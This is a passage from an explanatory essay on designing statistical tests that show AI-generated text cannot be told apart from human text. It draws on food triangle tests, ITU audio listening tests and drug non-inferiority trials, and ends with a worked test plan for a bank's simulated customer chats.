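The definition must include only efficient judges. Watermarked and unwatermarked text do differ, since someone with the key can easily recognise the watermark, and a judge with unlimited time could try every key. Sadasivan and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary AI text. A program that chooses words using a 64-bit random seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different answers to a prompt. People could write far more, so the TV is close to 1, but no practical detector could list all the program's answers. They therefore define a computational version of TV that counts only differences an efficient algorithm can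 find.

An experiment can only approximate this standard. Cryptographers prove that any efficient judge that succeeded could also solve a problem they believe to be intractable. Nobody has a mathematical description of human prose or real chatbot use on which to base such a proof, so a tester can only try the strongest judges available. A developer also can't shrink the judge's advantage by lengthening a key, because an imitation has none. And testing for a negligible advantage is impractical, since by the formula for equivalence tests, a margin of one in a million would take about 2.7 trillion trials.

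In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), Cao and Vempala give a version with finite limits, which is closer to what a pass mark needs. They call a language model ε-indistinguishable from its training text if no judge up to a given size, looking at *k* tokens at a time, has an average advantage above ε. They prove that training certain networks to predict the next token can achieve this. If a judge had a larger advantage, the developer could use it to make the model less likely to produce the continuations that the judge flags, which would improve the model's predictions. So if a slightly larger network can't improve the predictions by enough, no such judge exists.

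Halving ε in the guarantee multiplies the theorem's bound on the model's size by 16. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible network of each size, and it compares the model with its training text, not with people in a particular setting. BERT could still detect base models in Pagan and colleagues' experiments, so the theorem doesn't justify skipping the test. But a tester can make the same kind of claim and support it with measurements instead of a proof. For example, the tester might claim that no classifier of a stated size, trained on 10,000 labelled examples and shown 20 texts by one author, is right more than 55% of the time. The tester could then double the training data and the size of the classifier, and make the claim only if accuracy levels off below 55%.

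## What do other fields do when the best result is no difference?

Food companies, audio engineers and drug regulators often have to show that people cannot tell two things apart, or that a new product is no worse than an old one. Their written procedures cover how to choose judges, check that those judges could have found a difference, and decide when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Does the new recipe taste the same?

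A company that replaces an ingredient usually checks the result with a triangle test, in which each taster has to pick the odd one out of three samples. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), the international standard for this test, calls two products similar if they are alike enough to be used interchangeably.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis* (2018), an American standard for the same test, converts correct answers into an estimate of how many people truly notice the difference. It assumes that a share *D* of people always pick the right sample and that everyone else guesses, with a one-in-three chance of being right. The share of correct answers is then *C* = *D* + (1 − *D*)/3, so

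*D* = (3*C* − 1)/2.

If 26 of 60 tasters are right, *C* is 43.3% and *D* is 15%.

With 60 tasters, 27 or more correct answers show a difference at the 5% level. To claim similarity, the company must first set the maximum acceptable share of tasters who notice a difference. If that is 30%, ISO's 2020 draft of the standard allows at most 25 correct answers. With 25, the estimated share is 12.5%, and its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 28%. With 26, the upper limit is about 31%, which is above the maximum, so the company can claim neither a difference nor similarity.

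A stricter limit makes it harder for even a perfect substitute to pass. If the company accepts at most 20% of people noticing a difference, 60 tasters may give no more than 21 correct answers, and two identical recipes would pass only about 66% of the time. If the limit is 10%, the maximum is 17 correct answers, and identical recipes would pass about 25% of the time.

ISO suggests 24 to 30 tasters for showing a difference and about 60 for showing similarity. Similarity takes more tasters because a company claiming it has to rule out even small differences, while a company looking for a difference may care only about a large one. With the risks of a false "different" and a false "similar" both at 5%, the test needs 40 tasters for a difference that 40% of people notice, 147 for one that 20% notice and 572 for one that 10% notice. Swapping the two risks barely changes the number. For a difference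 that 30% of people notice, ASTM requires 40 tasters when the risk of a false "different" is 5% and the risk of a false "similar" is 20%, and 39 when those risks are swapped.

An example from the 1983 edition of the ISO standard, reprinted by FAO, the UN's food agency, has only 12 tasters. Eight of them were right, the minimum needed to show a difference. With seven, the test would not have shown a difference, even though an estimated 37.5% of the tasters would have noticed one.

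A company short of tasters might ask ten people to do the test three times each. ISO allows this for a difference claim but says that the 30 answers can't count as independent for a similarity claim. If the recipes are identical, everyone is guessing, and three guesses from one person are as informative as one guess from each of three people. But if some people notice a difference, the company has still sampled only ten people and may have missed the sensitive ones by chance.

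The 30% limit would be very lenient for an AI imitation. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, considers it almost always unreasonable to assume that people either always notice or always guess, and also measures the difference by d′. By ASTM's conversion table, a 30% share corresponds to a d′ of about 1.64. At that d′, a judge who knew what kind of difference to look for would be right in 88% of pairs. The limit may suit customers who eat a biscuit without looking for a change, but not a judge who is trying to identify a machine.

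### Does the compressed recording sound like the original?

Audio engineers do want listeners who are trying to catch a fault. *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes a blind test with three recordings. The listener knows that A is the original. One of B and C, chosen at random, is the compressed version, and the other is the original again, called the hidden reference. The listener can switch between all three, and then grades B and C against A on a scale from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

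Each trial's score is the compressed version's grade minus the hidden reference's. A listener who can't tell them apart will average about zero, while one who hears the fault will average below zero. The ITU calls for only expert listeners, trained beforehand on all the material they will grade, and recommends sessions of 20 to 30 minutes with no more than 10 to 15 trials. About 20 listeners are often enough, but a nearly perfect system needs more because fewer of them will be able to hear its faults.

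After the test, a statistical check on each listener's scores identifies those who seem to have been guessing, and the engineers can drop them. This is risky if the compressed version is perfect. Every listener would then be guessing, but with 20 listeners and a 5% test, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed by luck. Analyzing only the "experts" who passed would then show a difference that doesn't exist. ITU recommends including some items with known faults and, if too many of the other items seem faultless, leaving those seemingly faultless items out of the check.

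For recordings with more obvious faults, engineers use a test called MUSHRA, described in ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). Listeners grade several versions from 0 to 100. Among them are a hidden reference and two deliberately degraded versions, called anchors, which lack all sound above 3.5 kHz and 7 kHz. Engineers exclude a listener who does either of these on more than 15% of the items:

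- grades the hidden reference below 90, which means hearing faults in the original;
- grades the 7 kHz anchor above 90, which means missing an obvious fault.

If more than a quarter of the listeners grade the anchor above 90 on the same item, the item probably had little high-frequency sound to lose. The ITU then advises against excluding anyone because of that item. An AI tester could use the same rule to tell a careless judge from a control that was too subtle.

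### The argument over small listening tests

In the 1980s, many listening tests had only a few trials, and some testers took a non-significant result as evidence that listeners could hear no difference. Leventhal (1986) objected that such tests were biased against people who believed that good electronic components sound different. The audio magazine Stereophile later printed part of Leventhal's table of error rates for tests with two options per trial.

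| Trials | Correct answers required | Missed if truly right 60% of the time | Missed if truly right 70% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 12 | 83% | 55% |
| 50 | 32 | 66% | 14% |
| 100 | 59 | 38% | 0.7% |

With 16 trials, the risk of wrongly declaring a difference audible is under 4%, but the test misses more than half of the listeners who would be right 70% of the time.

One tester, Clark, ran a small test of an amplifier and took its non-significant result as confirmation that well-designed amplifiers differ little in sound. In a reply printed in Stereophile, Leventhal accepted that practical problems limit the number of trials and asked only that testers publish the risk of missing a real difference. Publishing that risk would have made Clark's claim much weaker.

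Leventhal (1994) also pointed out that a score significantly below chance can be a sign of a fault in the equipment, data handling or design, though it can also be bad luck. Leventhal and Huynh (1996) therefore describe a two-sided test for whether listeners did better or worse than chance.

### Is the new drug no worse than the old one?

Suppose an old drug cured 70% of patients in earlier trials and a placebo cured 40%. A company tests a new drug against the old one and decides in advance that the new one may be worse by at most 10 percentage points. With 600 patients on each drug, the new one cures 68% and the old one 70%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +3 points, so the new drug passes.

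Now suppose that most patients in both groups forgot to take their pills, and 40% of each group recovered anyway. The difference is zero, with an interval from about −5.5 to +5.5 points, so the new drug passes again, even if it is useless. The FDA notes that two treatments also look similar if neither worked. Unlike a finding that one drug is better, a finding of no difference does not show that the trial could have detected one.

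The company therefore needs separate evidence of assay sensitivity, the trial's ability to detect a less effective drug. FDA looks for evidence that similar trials in the past reliably told effective drugs from ineffective ones, and that nothing in the conduct of this trial undermined that ability. A more direct method is to give some patients a placebo. EMA expects the old drug to beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. In the trial with the forgotten pills, the old drug would do no better than the placebo.

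A placebo is often unethical when an effective drug exists. Without one, EMA wants the company to compare the old drug's results, the types of patients, the missing data and the departures from the plan with those of earlier trials. If the old drug performs differently from what the company assumed when it chose the margin, that margin may no longer be appropriate. AI testers can include an easy control without harming anyone.

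### Can patients guess what they are taking?

Drug trials also contain an imitation test, because the placebo has to pass for the drug. The FDA warns that patients who know they are on the drug may report better results because they expect to benefit. Researchers can check whether patients know by asking which treatment they think they got. A common measure, Bang's blinding index, subtracts the number of wrong guesses in a group from the number of right ones and divides by everyone in the group, including those who answered "don't know". It runs from −1 to 1, and the ideal is 0.

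Suppose a trial has 100 patients on the drug and 100 on the placebo, and in each group 60 guess "drug", 20 guess "placebo" and 20 don't know. The index is 0.4 for the drug group and −0.4 for the placebo group. The two groups answered alike, so the patients could not tell the treatments apart, even though the 0.4 on its own looks like a failure of blinding. Most of them probably just hoped for the drug.

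If the index were −0.4 in both groups, patients on the drug would tend to guess "placebo" and the others "drug". They would be detecting a real difference and misreading it, as the volunteers did with synthetic faces. Perhaps the placebo tastes bitter and people expect medicine to be bitter. The researchers would have to remove that difference, even though the patients guessed worse than chance.

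### A specification for an AI imitation test

Suppose a bank wants to test new versions of its help-desk software on simulated customer chats instead of private ones. Before collecting any data, it writes the following plan.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Simulated chats replace real ones in early software tests; the final check still uses real chats |
| Judges | 75 help-desk staff who read customer chats every day and get at least 15 of 20 training pairs right |
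| Format | Paired test: one real and one simulated chat about the same kind of request; the judge has to pick the real one and rate their confidence |
| Main pairs | 20 per judge, 1,500 in total |
| Positive controls | 2 easy, 2 medium and 8 hard pairs per judge, on which earlier judges were right 90%, 75% and 57% of the time |
| Real-against-real baseline | 4 pairs per judge |
| Margin | A win rate of 45% to 55% |
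| Positions | For each judge and type of pair, the simulated (or altered) chat is on the left half of the time, in random order |

The margin depends on the purpose. In the earlier example of simulated complaints, if the best possible judge is right in at most 55% of pairs, the software's error rates on real and simulated chats differ by at most 10 percentage points. The bank can accept that difference because it repeats the final check on real chats.

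For a 90% chance of passing a perfect imitation with a margin of ±5 points, the bank would need 1,082 pairs if all answers were independent. But answers from the same judge are correlated, because some judges are better than others. In a pilot, this correlation was 0.02, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points between the judges' long-run win rates. With 20 answers per judge, the bank needs 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38 times as many pairs, or about 1,493, which it rounds up to 1,500. Each chat appears only once, and no customer supplies more than one.

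The easy and medium controls use chats from two older simulators. For the hard control, a model rewrites one sentence of a real chat, and the judge has to tell the edited chat from an untouched one. Training uses more easy pairs, with feedback. Someone who guesses has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 right, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 99% chance. After training, the bank doesn't drop anyone for guessing on the main pairs, because judges should have to guess when an imitation is perfect.

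In the baseline pairs, both chats are real, but one has gone through the software that formats the simulated chats. That chat stands in for the simulated one, so its win rate should be 50%. If judges reject it more than half the time, they can tell the chats apart by their formatting.

The bank then applies these rules:

1. Calculate the win rate on the main pairs and its 90% interval, widened to allow for repeated answers by the same judge.
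2. Pass the simulator if the whole interval is between 45% and 55%, the judges were right on at least 85% of the easy pairs, and the 90% intervals for their accuracy on the medium and hard pairs are above 50%.
3. Fail it if the whole interval is outside 45–55% and the baseline's 95% interval includes 50%.
4. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

A fail is valid even if the controls don't work, because finding a large difference shows that the judges could find one. The table lists five possible results, assuming the easy and medium controls and the baseline all came out as they should.

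| Main pairs won | Win rate | 90% interval | Hard pairs right | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 765 of 1,500 | 51% | 48.5–53.5% | 345 of 600 | Pass |
| 600 of 1,500 | 40% | 37.6–42.4% | 345 of 600 | Fail |
| 900 of 1,500 | 60% | 57.6–62.4% | 345 of 600 | Fail |
| 810 of 1,500 | 54% | 51.5–56.5% | 345 of 600 | Undecided |
| 750 of 1,500 | 50% | 47.5–52.5% | 310 of 600 | Undecided |

At 60%, the simulator fails because judges consistently find its chats more realistic than real ones. Perhaps the simulated customers are too polite or explain their problems too clearly, and software that copes with them might struggle with actual customers.

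At a 54% win rate, the judges have shown they can tell the two kinds apart, but the difference may or may not be within the margin. Finding out whether it is would take about 9,300 pairs if the win rate stayed the same, so the bank would do better to improve the simulator and test it again on new chats.

The last row has a perfect win rate but still doesn't pass. The judges were right on only 51.7% of the hard pairs (interval 48.1% to 55.3%), so they may also have been too tired or careless to notice a slight fault in the simulated chats. The bank has the same problem here as the trial in which nobody took the pills.

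The baseline can also change a fail to undecided. If judges rejected the reformatted real chat in 180 of 300 baseline pairs, its win rate would be 40%, the same as the simulator's in the second row. The formatting alone could then explain the simulator's result.

A perfect simulator has about an 83% chance of passing. This is lower than the planned 90% because the judges must also pass the controls, which they would sometimes fail by chance.

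### What the test costs and what it can miss

Each judge sees 36 pairs, in three sessions of 12. At two minutes per pair, the 75 judges need 90 hours in total, plus 50 hours of training. The bank also needs a pilot of about 1,700 pairs, or 57 hours, to measure accuracy on the hard control to within about 2 points. At $30 an hour, the total is about $5,900. The main test uses 3,600 real chats from different customers, which may be harder to get than the funding. A margin of ±2 points would require about 9,300 main pairs and 467 judges.

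A pass applies only to this version of the simulator, these kinds of request and judges like these. ITU similarly treats the result of a listening test as strictly valid only for the listeners who took part. A trained classifier might separate the chats easily, and so might a person who saw a hundred of them together. Some of the current judges may already be able to tell them apart. If win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 7 points between judges, about one judge in six would have a long-run rate below 43%, but 20 pairs per judge are too few to identify which ones. The average would also hide any chats that judges recognised with certainty, though the confidence ratings may reveal a few.

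The 10-point limit on the difference in error rates may not hold either, because software can make errors because of things human judges never notice, such as an unusual pattern of spaces. The bank should also run its current software on the 1,500 real and 1,500 simulated chats from the main pairs and compare the error rates directly. If the software fails on about 20% of chats, this would measure the difference to within about 2.4 points, with 90% confidence. But the result would apply only to the current version, and the bank wants to use the simulated chats to test versions it hasn't built yet.
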